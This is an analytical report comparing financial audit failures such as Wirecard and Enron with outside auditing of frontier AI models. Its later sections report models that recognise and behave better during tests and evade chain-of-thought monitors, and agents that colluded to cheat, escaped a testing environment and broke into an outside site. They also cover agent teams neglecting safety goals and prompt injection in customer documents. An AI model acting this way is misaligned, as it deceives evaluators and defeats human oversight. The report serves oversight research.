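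| The audit profession largely supervised itself | The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) inspects audit firms | Inspectors review a selection of audits and do not repeat them |
| Watkins took her warning to the chief executive | The audit committee must have a way to receive anonymous complaints | Employees may still fear for their jobs |

An executive who certifies the accounts can no longer say they were somebody else's job, but can still claim to have been deceived. Richard Scrushy, who ran the hospital company HealthSouth, was the first chief executive to stand trial for false certification. All five of the company's former finance chiefs had pleaded guilty to taking part in a huge accounting fraud. Scrushy said they had hidden it from him, and in 2005 a jury acquitted him.

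The opinion on internal controls proved the most expensive reform. The SEC had expected companies to spend about $91,000 a year. In a 2005 survey by Financial Executives International, large companies put their first-year cost at $4.4 million on average, a figure that also includes auditors' fees. In *The Effect of SOX Section 404* (2010), Peter Iliev compared companies just above and below the size at which the rule applied. Companies that had to comply reported their earnings more cautiously, but the rule reduced the market value of small companies overall. The exemption for small companies is therefore defensible, although some of them may have weak controls.

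### Do inspections make auditors more careful?

Gipper, Leuz and Maffett studied how PCAOB inspections affected investors' behaviour (*Public Oversight and Reporting Credibility*, 2020). If a company reports higher profits than expected, its share price should rise more when investors trust the figures. Inspections began to affect companies at different times, depending on their auditor and financial year-end, so the researchers could compare companies already affected with those not yet affected. Investors reacted more strongly to earnings news once inspections applied, and trading around the publication of annual reports also increased.

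This is good evidence that investors found the accounts more believable, but investors could have been wrong. In *Does PCAOB inspection access improve audit quality?*, Phillip Lamoreaux (2016) looked at auditors' behaviour instead. Some countries had not let American inspectors in, so he could compare foreign auditors of American-listed companies who were open to inspection with those who were not. Auditors open to inspection were more likely to warn that a client might not survive and to report serious weaknesses in its controls.

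Inspectors still find many poor audits. PCAOB staff reported that 46 per cent of the audits inspected in 2023 had at least one serious deficiency, meaning the auditor had not gathered enough evidence for its opinion. In 2024 the figure was 39 per cent overall and 20 per cent for the four largest firms. Inspectors choose many audits because they are risky, so these rates do not apply to all audits, and most of the accounts were probably correct. Still, the findings suggest that a clean audit opinion often rests on less first-hand evidence than its readers assume.

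### Who finds frauds

Auditors and regulators bring only a minority of large frauds to light. In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010), Dyck, Morse and Zingales traced how 216 alleged frauds at large American companies came out between 1996 and 2004. Employees revealed 17 per cent of them. The media and regulators outside the financial markets, such as industry authorities, each revealed 13 per cent. Auditors revealed 10 per cent and the SEC 7 per cent. The auditors' share understates what they do, because the data exclude frauds that auditors prevent or make clients correct quietly.

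Of the employees who exposed fraud and whose names became public, 82 per cent lost their jobs, left under pressure or had their duties changed. Financial rewards seem to have encouraged employees to speak up, though. A person who exposes fraud against the US government can claim a share of the money it recovers, which makes whistleblowing more rewarding in health care, where the government pays many of the bills. Employees revealed 41 per cent of the frauds in health care and 14 per cent elsewhere. Dodd-Frank extended such rewards to securities fraud generally, and the SEC has since paid whistleblowers more than $2 billion.

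Dyck, Morse and Zingales later used Andersen's collapse to estimate how much corporate fraud goes undetected (*How pervasive is corporate fraud?*, 2024). Andersen's clients all needed a new auditor in 2002, and the new firms had strong reason to search the old accounts. If Andersen's clients were no more dishonest than other companies, any extra frauds found among them show how much normal checking misses. The researchers estimated that about a third of frauds come to light in normal times, and that roughly 10 per cent of large listed companies commit securities fraud in any given year, with a range of 7 to 14 per cent. If Andersen's clients were more dishonest than average, the true share of undetected fraud is lower.

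### Germany's law after Wirecard

Germany responded to the Wirecard scandal with the Financial Market Integrity Strengthening Act (FISG) of 2021. Previously, a private panel examined suspect accounts first and BaFin could generally take over only afterwards, so each had a reason to wait for the other. The law made BaFin solely responsible for these examinations. BaFin can also announce publicly that it is about to examine a company's accounts, according to Bloomberg Tax's *How the Wirecard Case Has Impacted the German Audit Market*.

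FISG also required large listed companies to have an audit committee, which Wirecard had lacked for most of its existence, and let committee members question department heads through the chair. Listed companies must change their audit firm after ten years, without the extensions the old rules allowed.

Auditors' liability rose sharply. A merely careless auditor used to owe a listed client at most €4 million per audit. The limit is now €16 million, and there is no limit if the auditor was grossly negligent. The limit matters more in Germany than in many countries because German auditors cannot legally agree a lower one with their clients, as Bloomberg Tax points out. Auditors objected that unlimited liability would push medium-sized firms out of the market for listed companies and leave even more of it to the four largest firms. This objection is serious because a shortage of alternatives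 already makes the large firms hard to punish.

### Where the proceedings against EY stand

The higher limits apply only to accounts from 2022 onwards, so EY's liability to Wirecard for its opinions on the 2014 to 2018 accounts depends on the old law. If EY was only negligent, it could owe the company at most about €20 million for those five group audits. The old limit does not apply if an auditor acted with intent, which under German law can include seeing that the accounts were probably false and accepting the risk.

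When the Auditor Oversight Body, known as APAS, sanctioned EY in 2023, it made no formal decision on whether the firm had acted with intent or negligence, according to The Irish Times' *German audit watchdog bans EY over Wirecard work* (2023). APAS found breaches of duty in the Wirecard audits for 2016 to 2018, fined EY €500,000 and barred it for two years from taking on new audits of companies "of public interest", which include listed companies and banks. EY could still renew existing contracts, according to Accounting Today's *EY Germany handed two-year ban after audit failures*. Compliance Chief 360's *EY Germany Fined Over Wirecard Audits* reported that five current and former EY auditors also faced fines of €23,000 to €300,000. APAS said the law did not allow a separate penalty for each breach.

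Michael Jaffé, Wirecard's insolvency administrator, is suing EY for €1.5 billion in Stuttgart. PYMNTS reported that he filed the suit in December 2023, about a week after a group of investors sued for more than €700 million. Because of the old limit, Jaffé's claim probably depends on proving intent, so he needs to know what the auditors thought at the time. In December 2025 the Federal Court of Justice, Germany's highest civil court, ordered EY to give him access to its files on the 2016 to 2019 audits and on Project Ring, the investigation in India. heise reports that a lower court had let EY hold back internal working papers and notes of personal impressions, but the Federal Court found that EY had not justified this. Jaffé could not get the files for 2014 and 2015 because he had waited too long to claim them.

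Shareholders have had less success. Nearly 8,700 of them had sued and another 19,000 had registered claims, according to stol.it's *Wirecard-Skandal*. German law lets a court decide questions common to many investors' suits in one model case. In February 2025, Bavaria's highest civil court excluded the claims against EY from the Wirecard model case, which covered only false information given to the market (BayObLG, 2025). The court reasoned that Wirecard, not EY, had published the annual reports containing EY's opinions. It held that an auditor who accepts an audit does not take on the task of informing the market about the result.

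This reasoning does not fit well with how investors use an audit, since they see only the published opinion. But the ruling concerned which claims belong in a model case, not whether EY had done its job. The Federal Court of Justice upheld it in a decision made public in October 2026. The lead plaintiff, a bank employee who lost half a million euros, had appealed along with 1,076 others, as Knauth (2026) reports in *Wirecard-Skandal*. Shareholders can still sue EY individually for breaching its audit duties. Their lawyers welcomed the decision and want to restart suits that had been waiting for the model case, according to *BGH beendet Musterverfahren gegen EY im Fall Wirecard* (2026). Lenders have a clearer path because a separate ruling, described by the law firm Glade Michel Wirtz (2026), held that the model case law covers only investors, so a bank suing EY over its loans need not wait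 for the model case.

EY matters to shareholders because they will probably get nothing from Wirecard itself. About 50,000 of them registered claims totalling €8.5 billion, while the insolvency estate holds about €650 million. In November 2025 the Federal Court of Justice ruled that shareholders' claims rank behind those of ordinary creditors such as banks, suppliers and former employees, as Reiter and Kleinmann (2026) explain in *No money for Wirecard shareholders from insolvency estate*. The judges reasoned that shareholders had accepted the risks of ownership in return for a share of the profits, and that being deceived about the shares' value did not make them lenders.

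Taylor Wessing (2025) puts all creditors' claims at about €15.4 billion. If that total includes the shareholders' claims, equal treatment would have given everyone about 4 cents per euro before costs. Ranking the shareholders last gives the other creditors about 9 cents. American bankruptcy law also puts defrauded shareholders behind creditors. The rule gives shareholders a reason to watch a company closely, but Wirecard's small shareholders could not check a bank account in Singapore.

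### Andersen, and whether four firms can be threatened

Andersen was convicted of obstructing justice, although its fate is often cited as the ultimate penalty for a bad audit. In October 2001, with an SEC inquiry under way, its staff began shredding large quantities of Enron documents. Prosecutors charged the whole firm in March 2002, and a jury convicted it that June. Clients had already been leaving for months. Andersen stopped auditing listed companies by the end of August, and the firm, which had about 85,000 people worldwide, broke up. A judge later fined it $500,000.

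The Supreme Court unanimously overturned Andersen's conviction in May 2005. It held that the trial judge had let the jury convict without finding that the firm knew it was doing wrong. By then only about 200 employees were left, so the reversal came too late for thousands who had never worked on Enron. It also did not clear Andersen's audits, which the trial had not judged.

Prosecutors seem to have become more cautious. In August 2005 KPMG admitted selling fraudulent tax shelters, and the government agreed to drop the criminal charge if the firm paid $456 million and accepted a monitor. A conviction might have left only three large audit firms. Many multinational companies would then have struggled to find an auditor, because one of the three might already be their consultant and another might audit their main competitor. The four firms therefore know that a threat to close one of them is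 hard to believe.

Narrower penalties are more credible. In 2006 Japan's financial regulator suspended ChuoAoyama, the Japanese member of the PwC network, from most statutory audits for two months over a fraud at the cosmetics company Kanebo. *Audit Quality and Auditor Reputation* (Skinner and Srinivasan, 2012) found that about a quarter of ChuoAoyama's clients left after the suspension, although Japanese auditors faced little risk from lawsuits. The firm closed the following year, but PwC survived, partly because it had set up a second Japanese firm. In 2024 Chinese authorities suspended PwC's mainland audit firm for six months and fined it 441 million yuan, about $62 million, over its audits of the property developer Evergrande, while the rest of the network kept operating.

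APAS's penalty was milder than either suspension because EY could keep its existing clients. EY still lost Commerzbank, the asset manager DWS and the state-owned bank KfW, and by April 2023 it had won no significant new audit clients since the scandal, according to The Irish Times. Losing business probably deters a large firm more than a €500,000 fine. But clients reacted only after the fraud was public, and a company looking for a lenient auditor has no reason to leave. A regulator can act earlier, without closing the whole network, by barring an individual partner or suspending a national office when inspections find repeated failures.

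## Who checks an AI system, and on whose evidence

A listed company must publish audited accounts, but an AI developer can generally release a model without any outsider agreeing that it is safe. Outsiders do examine the most advanced models, though, and customers, insurers and governments have begun to rely on their results.

These are general-purpose models such as OpenAI's GPT-6.2 and Anthropic's Claude, which answer questions, write software and can work for hours as "agents" with little supervision. Before releasing one, a developer tests whether it could help someone make a biological weapon or break into computers, and whether it deceives users or gets round restrictions. The developer then publishes a summary of the results, called a system card. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) compares the system card with a company's financial statements.

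### Who vouches for a model

The outside evaluators include METR, a non-profit that tests what AI agents can do, and Apollo Research, which specialises in deception by AI models. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the American Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) do similar work for governments. Other parties examine the developer, or a product built on its model, less directly.

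| Party | What it examines | Who grants access | Who pays | What it takes from the developer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Its own models, safeguards and procedures | Itself | Itself | Everything |
| Outside evaluator | Dangerous abilities, deception, some safeguards | The developer | Donors and developers | The model version, the test interface, facts about training |
| Government institute | Similar risks, especially to national security | The developer, by agreement | Taxpayers | The same, sometimes with internal documents |
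| Certifier | Security and management routines | The company that wants the certificate | That company | Policies, records and staff explanations |
| Company deploying the model | How it performs in its own product | Itself for the product, the developer for the model | Itself | The system card and notice of changes |
| Insurer | The likely number and size of claims | The applicant for cover | Policyholders | Mostly second-hand evidence, such as certificates and test results |
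| Regulator | Whether the developer meets its legal duties | The law | Taxpayers | Published policies and incident reports |

The private evaluators are small. In January 2026 Brundage and colleagues put METR at roughly 21 to 50 staff and Apollo at 15 to 20, while AISI had more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year. The private evaluators depend on donations and payments from developers. Even one that takes no money from a developer needs its goodwill to get access to the next model, so it may hesitate to publish a harsh finding.

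Much of the evaluators' work reaches the public inside the developer's document. In OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the chapter on alignment (whether the model behaves as its developer intends) is about 23 pages long. AISI's evaluation takes up about two of those pages, and Apollo's fits on one. A short summary can be fair, but a reader cannot tell whether it is without the evaluator's full report.

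Certificates mostly cover ordinary information security, such as who can log in to a company's systems. Many customers ask for them, and the methods for checking this kind of security are mature. But a company can hold a valid security certificate while its model gives dangerous advice, because the certifier never tested the model. Brundage and colleagues found that outsiders scrutinize security problems specific to AI far less, such as the theft of a model's weights, the numbers that store what it has learned.

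Insurers could in principle demand better evidence, since they lose money when a risk turns out worse than expected. Some have instead moved to exclude harm caused by AI from their policies. An insurer that offers cover is unlikely to be able to examine a developer directly and will probably rely on someone else's certificate or audit. A customer may then take the insurance as a sign that the insurer has looked closely at the model.

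### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act sets the strictest duties for general-purpose models that could cause harm on a large scale. Developers must test these models, including with simulated attacks, and must reduce the risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. The European Commission can fine these developers under the Act from August 2026.

A voluntary code of practice explains how a developer can comply. Developers who sign it must also bring in independent outside evaluators, including after release, if they can find qualified ones. Models similar enough to one already shown to be safe are exempt from this requirement. As of January 2026, Meta and the Chinese developers had not signed, according to Brundage and colleagues.

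California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and report critical incidents to the state. When they release a new model, they must also disclose how much outside evaluators were involved in assessing it, but a developer that used none can say so and still comply. New York's RAISE Act imposes similar duties from January 2027, with 72 hours to report an incident, and like SB 53 it does not require an outside audit.

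An AI evaluator is therefore a weaker gatekeeper than an auditor. It can warn the developer or the public, but it cannot stop a release. The state laws also let developers largely decide what their safety policies say. A regulator can punish a company for breaking its own promises, but if the promises were vague, a violation is much harder to prove.

### The case for outside audits

Brundage and colleagues want audits that go well beyond today's evaluations. An auditor would use confidential information to verify a developer's claims about safety and security and to judge its practices against outside standards. The 48 authors include people from METR, Apollo and an insurance company, whose employers might gain work from such a system. That is a reason to read the proposal critically, but these authors also know what evaluators currently get to see.

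An AI developer that has spent heavily on a model and fears a competitor's launch has reasons to decide that its tests are good enough. Its staff may also share assumptions that an outsider would question. Publishing more information would help only up to a point, since some details are trade secrets and others could help criminals, so an outsider has to examine the confidential material and explain to everyone else what it means.

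As with the forty banks, a developer's customers could share one audit instead of each investigating the developer. Without a credible audit, a careless developer can make the same promises as a careful one at lower cost. There is also some evidence that outside testing improves safety, since AISI and CAISI have found problems before release that developers then fixed.

Brundage and colleagues would not leave all checking of AI systems to governments, because they doubt that public agencies can pay enough to hire and keep the necessary experts, or adapt quickly enough. They prefer private auditors overseen by a public body like the PCAOB, the American board that inspects audit firms. The public body would set standards, inspect the auditors' work and withdraw their credentials if necessary.

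The audit would cover the whole company, because an accurate test of one model can mislead people about the rest of the company. A developer may protect its public chatbot well but have a more dangerous version that only its staff use. It may change the chatbot's filters a week after the test, or leave the model's weights exposed on an internal server. Two answers from separate conversations may also be harmless individually but dangerous when combined.

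### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues propose four levels so that readers know how much an auditor has verified. The costs are their own rough guesses.

| Level | Duration | Main evidence | What the auditor may still miss | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: limited | Weeks to a few months | Tests through the developer's interface, some documents, company statements | Abilities that only skilled testers can bring out; any deliberate concealment | $300,000–600,000 |
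| 2: moderate | Months | Partial view of the model's workings, internal records, interviews, repeats of the company's own tests | Problems outside the sample; hidden training runs; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| 3: high | Several years | Full access to all models, continuous monitoring, authority to examine anything | Tampering with the monitoring itself; collusion | Several million dollars a year |
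| 4: very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident logs, hardware checks, surprise inspections, several separate teams | Entirely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

They recommend level 1 for all developers near the frontier and level 2 soon for the most advanced. In January 2026 they thought only level 1 was achievable. They expected level 2 to be possible by mid-year and levels 3 and 4 perhaps during 2027, if investment began quickly.

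The levels largely measure how much the auditor checks first-hand. At level 1 the auditor accepts most of the company's statements without checking them, and at level 2 it still assumes that the company is not actively deceiving it. EY made much the same assumption about Wirecard's trustee. An audit at either recommended level would not reliably catch a developer that deliberately hid a model, so a buyer who sees only the word "audited" could badly overestimate what the auditor knows. The proposal would require the report to state the level and scope, which should help if people read them.

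### What carries over from accounting

Financial auditing shows that outsiders can examine very sensitive information without leaking it. It also offers useful distinctions, such as that between error and fraud. But Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that financial auditors have a poor record of finding deliberate fraud. They conclude that AI auditors must either state openly that their audit does not cover deception or get the much deeper access needed to detect it.

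The paper traces the failures at Enron and Wirecard to auditors who depended on a few large clients and, at Enron, also to Andersen's consulting work. It recommends that lead auditors own no shares in the developer, wait before moving between auditor and developer, and receive the same fee whatever they find. These rules would be harder to apply in AI. In other fields, a firm's independence comes into question if one client provides more than 10 or 15 per cent of its fees, but there are so few frontier developers that an AI auditor could easily exceed that. Insurers, a public fund or an industry levy could pay for audits instead. The paper does not choose between these options, but calls for progress on the question by the end of 2026.

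The diagnosis fits Andersen better than EY, whose decisive failure was accepting the trustee's letters. An auditor paid by a public fund could make the same mistake. Independence makes it easier for an auditor to ask for better evidence, but someone still has to specify what evidence is good enough.

There is no agreed measure of safety for AI models. Accountants argue about profit, but they share a set of rules and measure it in euros or dollars. AI evaluators use different tests and pass marks, and they have different ideas of what counts as a dangerous ability, so two of them can examine the same model competently and reach opposite conclusions.

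Auditors of AI systems also can't reconcile a developer's records with an outside source such as a bank's, because nobody outside the developer keeps an independent record of what a model can do. The closest equivalent is a check on computing power. A developer that runs 10,000 chips continuously for 30 days uses 7.2 million chip-hours. If its declared work accounts for only 6 million, an auditor can ask what the other 1.2 million were for, and might discover an undisclosed model. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to do this at the higher levels, but admit that it is technically difficult. The check would also show only that a model exists, not how it behaves.

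Enron's finance chief knew what his partnerships were for, but AI developers who wrongly describe a model as safe often don't intend to deceive anyone. Their own tests may have missed something. Punishing lies does little to prevent that kind of error, and asking developers for more documents may not help either, since the missing fact may not be in any of them.

AI evaluators have one large advantage over auditors, who cannot replay a company's financial year. Two teams can run the same tests on identical copies of a model and compare the results.

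### Too few auditors and too little agreement

Brundage and colleagues estimate that only a few hundred people worldwide work full time on outside safety assessments of frontier models, so critics can reasonably question whether anyone is ready to do this work. If governments suddenly required audits, developers would probably find someone to sign them, and many of the audits would be poor. Brundage and colleagues suggest training academics, accrediting auditors and increasing demand gradually, partly through government purchasing.

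If standards are fixed, a developer can train its model to do well on a known test without making it safer, and a standard that takes years to write may be out of date by the time it is finished. If standards are loose, developers can look for a lenient auditor. The proposal would keep the goals stable and let auditors change their methods. That seems sensible, but it gives auditors a lot of discretion when AI auditing barely exists as a profession.

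Cost is a weaker objection for the largest developers. Even $1 million is small beside the $25 million that Enron paid for one year's audit. A start-up, however, might drop a product rather than pay that much. A lawsuit from a developer or an injured customer could ruin a small non-profit evaluator, so it may avoid testing the most dangerous models. Brundage and colleagues favour some legal protection for those who test in good faith, but warn against protection so broad that neither the developer nor the auditor would be liable for harm.

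Secrecy makes all these problems harder to judge. Developers and evaluators usually work under confidential contracts, and some system cards mention outside testers without naming them. A group of evaluators has responded with a standard, AEF-1, for disclosing who did the testing, what access they had, who could restrict publication and any conflicts of interest.

### Testing the version that the developer supplies

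SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes one such assessment unusually clearly. SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, received access to GPT-6.2 Astra on 26 October. OpenAI supplied several versions with different safeguards, including one with no biological safeguards. OpenAI also suggested ways to bring out the model's full abilities, but SecureBio chose its own methods.

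In one test, SecureBio asks a model for help evading the screening that DNA suppliers use to stop dangerous orders. Earlier pre-release models had refused every request even with OpenAI's separate biological filters switched off, but the first version of GPT-6.2 Astra tested without them refused only 2.1 per cent. SecureBio reported the problem, and OpenAI provided a new version that refused every request. Versions with the filters on had always refused, but SecureBio wanted the model itself to refuse as well because users can sometimes get past a filter. SecureBio delivered its final report on 13 November, four days before the public release.

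An outsider found a fault through first-hand examination, and the developer corrected it. The assessment resembles level 1 in the audit proposal in its length and its focus on one kind of risk, although the version without safeguards is closer to level 2.

The evaluators share a common source because they all get access to the model from its developer. SecureBio's findings apply to the released model only if OpenAI released the version it had supplied for testing. AISI and Apollo depend on the same kind of assurance when they test a model before release. If a developer mistakenly gave all three an outdated version, three favourable reports would contain no more information about the released model than one.

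Such mistakes can happen without bad faith. Brundage and colleagues describe developers who update a model during a test, change a setting without notice or switch to a weaker version when their computers are overloaded. Developers also often won't promise not to train on an evaluator's questions. If they do train on them, the next model may score well because the answers were in its training data.

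An evaluator can repeat some of its tests after release through an ordinary customer account and compare the answers with those from before release. This would catch a large mismatch with little effort, though an ordinary customer cannot switch off the safeguards. Protected computing environments could also keep the evaluator's questions secret from the developer and the developer's model secret from the evaluator. Anthropic and AISI have tried this with the software group OpenMined, but only on small systems not used in products.

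### Models that recognise tests

Even with perfect access, evaluators would still all rely on the model's behaviour during tests. Researchers use the term "evaluation awareness" for signs that a model has recognised a situation as a test. If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, its results can mislead every evaluator in the same direction.

According to Fortune's *‘I think you’re testing me’* (2025), Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 rarely deceived anyone in Apollo's tests, but Apollo could not rule out that this was partly because the model recognised that it was being tested. Anthropic still considered the model safe, and said it urgently needed more realistic tests.

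The problem has since grown. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published on 17 November, reports more signs of evaluation awareness in GPT-6.2 Astra than in GPT-6 Astra. It also reports that the new model was better, in some tests, at evading monitors that read its chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes down before it answers. Discussing these findings in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, Mowshowitz (2026) argues that if tests are becoming more misleading, an unchanged score means the developer is losing ground.

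An invented example shows how much this can weaken the evidence. Suppose a model misbehaves in 1 out of 100 ordinary tasks, and three evaluators each run 200 realistic tests, 600 in all. If the model behaves in tests as it does elsewhere, the chance that all three see nothing wrong is about 0.2 per cent. Suppose instead that it recognises 90 per cent of the tests and behaves perfectly in those. It then misbehaves in 1 test out of 1,000, and the chance that all three see nothing wrong rises to about 55 per cent. If it recognises every test and behaves perfectly in all of them, adding more evaluators would not reveal the misbehaviour.

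Reading the chain of thought should provide a check separate from the test itself, because a model may write there that it suspects a test. But a model can also recognise a test without writing this down, and Mowshowitz thinks GPT-6 Astra already did so. Testing and reading the chain of thought would then fail in the same cases. He still expects monitors that see both the reasoning and the actions to catch particular attempts at sabotage or escape, at least for now.

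Evaluation awareness makes a good test result weaker evidence, though it does not prove that GPT-6.2 Astra behaves worse outside tests. A model can recognise a test and act exactly as it would have anyway. OpenAI acknowledged the limits of good results in September, when it added to the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* that an absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings". It told readers to weigh the results together with the findings on evaluation awareness. A deploying company that reads only the scores will miss that warning. Records of real use would be better evidence, because the model has no test to recognise there, but the developer holds most of those as well.

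### The dismissals at OpenAI

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that a group of its agents had escaped from a testing environment and broken into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. OpenAI brought in METR, a safety organisation, to investigate. Two METR staff members and a contractor from Redwood Research, another safety organisation, published METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) on 26 August.

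About 1,200 agents used an unauthorised message board to cheat on a task, and around 700 joined the attack to get the answers. Jackson and Ford (2026) point out in *The report into OpenAI's escaping models reveals a deeper problem* that an OpenAI team had already noticed in late May that an agent was using a message board. Jackson and Ford found the limits of METR's investigation even more alarming than the incident.

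On 9 October OpenAI confirmed that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". It said an investigation had found that they broke clear policies on handling sensitive information, and it said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The company was no more specific, according to *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026).

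The researchers reject this account. Korbak says he was told the reason was how he had communicated with METR, but was given no further details. He says talking to METR was his job. Balesni had worked with other companies to keep it possible to monitor AI systems. According to the three researchers' letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups, he took care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. He believes OpenAI fired them for putting safety ahead of its short-term interests. The letter also urged OpenAI to keep its promise to allow outside safety monitors inside the company. Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, reported that OpenAI replied with an internal memo as well as its public statement.

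The public statements don't settle who is right, which would require seeing the messages themselves and the rules that applied to them. A researcher can break a genuine confidentiality rule while trying to help an evaluator, and a company can enforce the rule partly because it dislikes the evaluator's findings.

The effect on evidence depends only partly on the answer. Outside investigators need employees to tell them which records exist and which tests looked odd. If employees are unsure what they may say, the cautious ones will say little, and investigators will have to rely more on what management chooses to show them. The researchers fear that the way OpenAI talked about the dismissals has already discouraged open disagreement inside the company.

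A developer could reduce the uncertainty by agreeing in writing, before an investigation starts, which employees may speak to the evaluator and what they may share. California's SB 53 protects certain employees who report serious dangers to the state's attorney general, to federal authorities or to colleagues with the power to act, but it does not include private evaluators such as METR among those recipients.

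## Dividing the checks on an AI deployment among several parties

A company that deploys an AI system usually depends on several other parties to check it. The failures at Enron, Wirecard and Citibank, along with research on double checks, suggest a procedure for dividing that work. Nobody has tested whether companies that follow the whole procedure have fewer failures.

1. List the conditions that must hold for the system to be safe to use.
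2. Name one party to verify each condition first-hand.
3. Trace where that party's evidence comes from, and mark common sources.
4. Have every party state in writing what it did not check and on whom it relied.
5. Make second checks blind where possible.
6. Plant known faults and count how many the checkers catch.
7. Give warnings a route around the party being checked, and name who can stop the system.
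8. Repeat the relevant steps when the model, its tools or its use changes.

Suppose an American home insurer wants an AI agent to settle claims for water damage. The agent reads the customer's form, photographs and repair estimate, compares them with the policy, and pays claims of up to $5,000 by itself. Larger claims go to a human handler. A developer supplies the model, and a software firm, the integrator, connects it to the insurer's records and payment system. An outside evaluator tests the finished agent, the insurer's risk team approves its use, and the state regulator can examine the insurer. All figures about this insurer are invented.

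Real insurers are only starting to do this. Edin Imsirovic of AM Best, which rates insurers' finances, told state regulators in August 2026 that AI agents in insurance were mostly in early pilots, according to minutes from the regulators' national association, the NAIC (2026).

### Conditions and verifiers (steps 1 and 2)

A useful condition is specific enough that someone could show within days that it is false. "The agent is safe" is too vague to check. The insurer could write 60 such specific conditions, but each needs a verifier, so it makes sense to start with those covering failures that would be expensive or impossible to undo. At the NAIC meeting, the Nevada regulator Gennady Stolyarov contrasted a chatbot misinforming a customer, which staff can correct, with an agent irreversibly deleting an insurer's claims records to save storage space.

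Drawing up the list might take two days with people from claims, payments and the legal department. They will be tempted to list only conditions that somebody already measures, and they have probably done so if the first draft has a test result beside every condition.

The insurer settles on six conditions and asks all five parties what they have done about each. "Verifies" means a first-hand check.

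| Condition | Developer | Integrator | Evaluator | Risk team | Regulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent pays the right amount on ordinary claims | Not checked | Relies on evaluator | Verifies | Relies on evaluator | Relies on risk team |
| It ignores instructions hidden in customers' documents | Verifies for the model alone | Relies on developer | Verifies | Relies on evaluator | Not checked |
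| It treats similar customers alike | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked | Verifies | Relies on risk team |
| It cannot pay more than $5,000 on a claim | Not checked | Relies on risk team | Relies on integrator | Relies on integrator | Relies on risk team |
| The live agent uses the model version that the evaluator tested | Verifies | Relies on developer | Relies on developer | Relies on integrator | Not checked |
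| Staff can stop all payments within ten minutes | Not checked | Verifies | Not checked | Relies on integrator | Relies on risk team |

Nobody verified the payment limit. The integrator assumed that the insurer's payment system would refuse large payments, as it does for human handlers. The risk team read in the integrator's design document that the agent could not pay more than $5,000 and assumed the integrator had built in a limit. The evaluator tested a copy of the agent with a simulated payment system. The only limit is a sentence in the agent's instructions, which the agent might misread or a fraudster might persuade it to ignore.

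To fix this, the insurer makes its payments manager the verifier. The manager signs in with the agent's credentials and tries to send $5,001 to an account the insurer owns. The payment goes through, so the payments department sets a limit in the payment system, where the agent cannot change it. The manager then tries two payments of $3,000 on the same claim, because a limit on single payments would not stop the agent from splitting a large one. The whole process takes about a day.

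The best verifier has access to the evidence, understands it and gains nothing from a favourable result. These qualities often conflict. For example, the developer knows best which version of the model is running, but it would also be responsible if the wrong version were deployed. The evaluator can do a quick second check by running 50 of its test claims through the live agent and comparing the answers with the earlier ones.

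Companies often give the job of verifying a condition to a committee or department, so no particular person does it. An easy way to detect this is to ask two people separately who verified the payment limit. If they name different people, it's likely that nobody verified it.

### Naming an owner in teams of AI agents

Experiments with AI agents give some support to naming an owner. *AI Organizations Are More Effective but Less Aligned than Individual Agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) found that teams of agents met business goals better than single agents but followed their developers' intentions less closely. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) investigated why.

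In one task, agents wrote a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95 per cent of cases at an average cost of no more than $1,000 per patient. Treatment cost $4,000 and discharge $500. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so the program had to treat at least 27 patients to reach the 95 per cent target. Even if it discharged everyone else, the average cost would be $1,445. The agents therefore could not meet both goals, and the researchers measured which one they gave up. Sometimes a single agent did all the work, and sometimes a team did, with a manager agent dividing it among eight coding agents.

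With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for teams than for single agents. The gap was about 35 points for two other Claude models and 5 points or less for the remaining two. Teams ran the finished program on real data less often, so they saw fewer dangerous results, and they were less likely to try to fix the ones they saw. These differences in behaviour accounted statistically for 84 per cent of the gap. In a second task, recommending news articles while avoiding misinformation, they accounted for 16 per cent, and that result was not statistically significant.

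Having the agents review each other's work did not reliably help, even when the reviewers were told to look for safety problems. In the sepsis task, telling every coding agent that it was personally responsible for safety did not close the gap either, nor did requiring it to report concerns to the manager. The researchers then made one coding agent the safety lead, with responsibility for the whole program and permission to change any part of it. They also tried having the manager write down the safety requirements for everyone.

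| Arrangement | Sepsis task: gain over an ordinary team | News task: gain over an ordinary team |
|---|---|---|
| Group chat | 12.5 points | 4.3 points |
| Written safety requirements | 15.2 points | 5.3 points |
| Safety lead | 26.4 points | 1.5 points |
| Safety lead and written requirements | 31.8 points | 8.5 points |
| Single agent instead of a team | 24.1 points | 12.4 points |

The points are percentage points of each task's safety score, averaged over five models. A safety lead with written requirements was the most reliable arrangement, while a lead alone made little difference in the news task. All the models came from Anthropic. The tasks also rewarded caution, since a program that treated everyone for sepsis would have scored perfectly on safety. An insurer can't rely on caution alone, because an agent that refuses every doubtful claim harms honest customers.

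### Does a single owner become a single point of failure?

A named owner can be wrong, overworked, on holiday or corrupt, and everyone else may be less careful because someone else is responsible. The news task gives this objection some support. With Claude Opus 4.1, teams with a safety lead scored 5.6 points lower than ordinary teams, though the difference may be due to chance.

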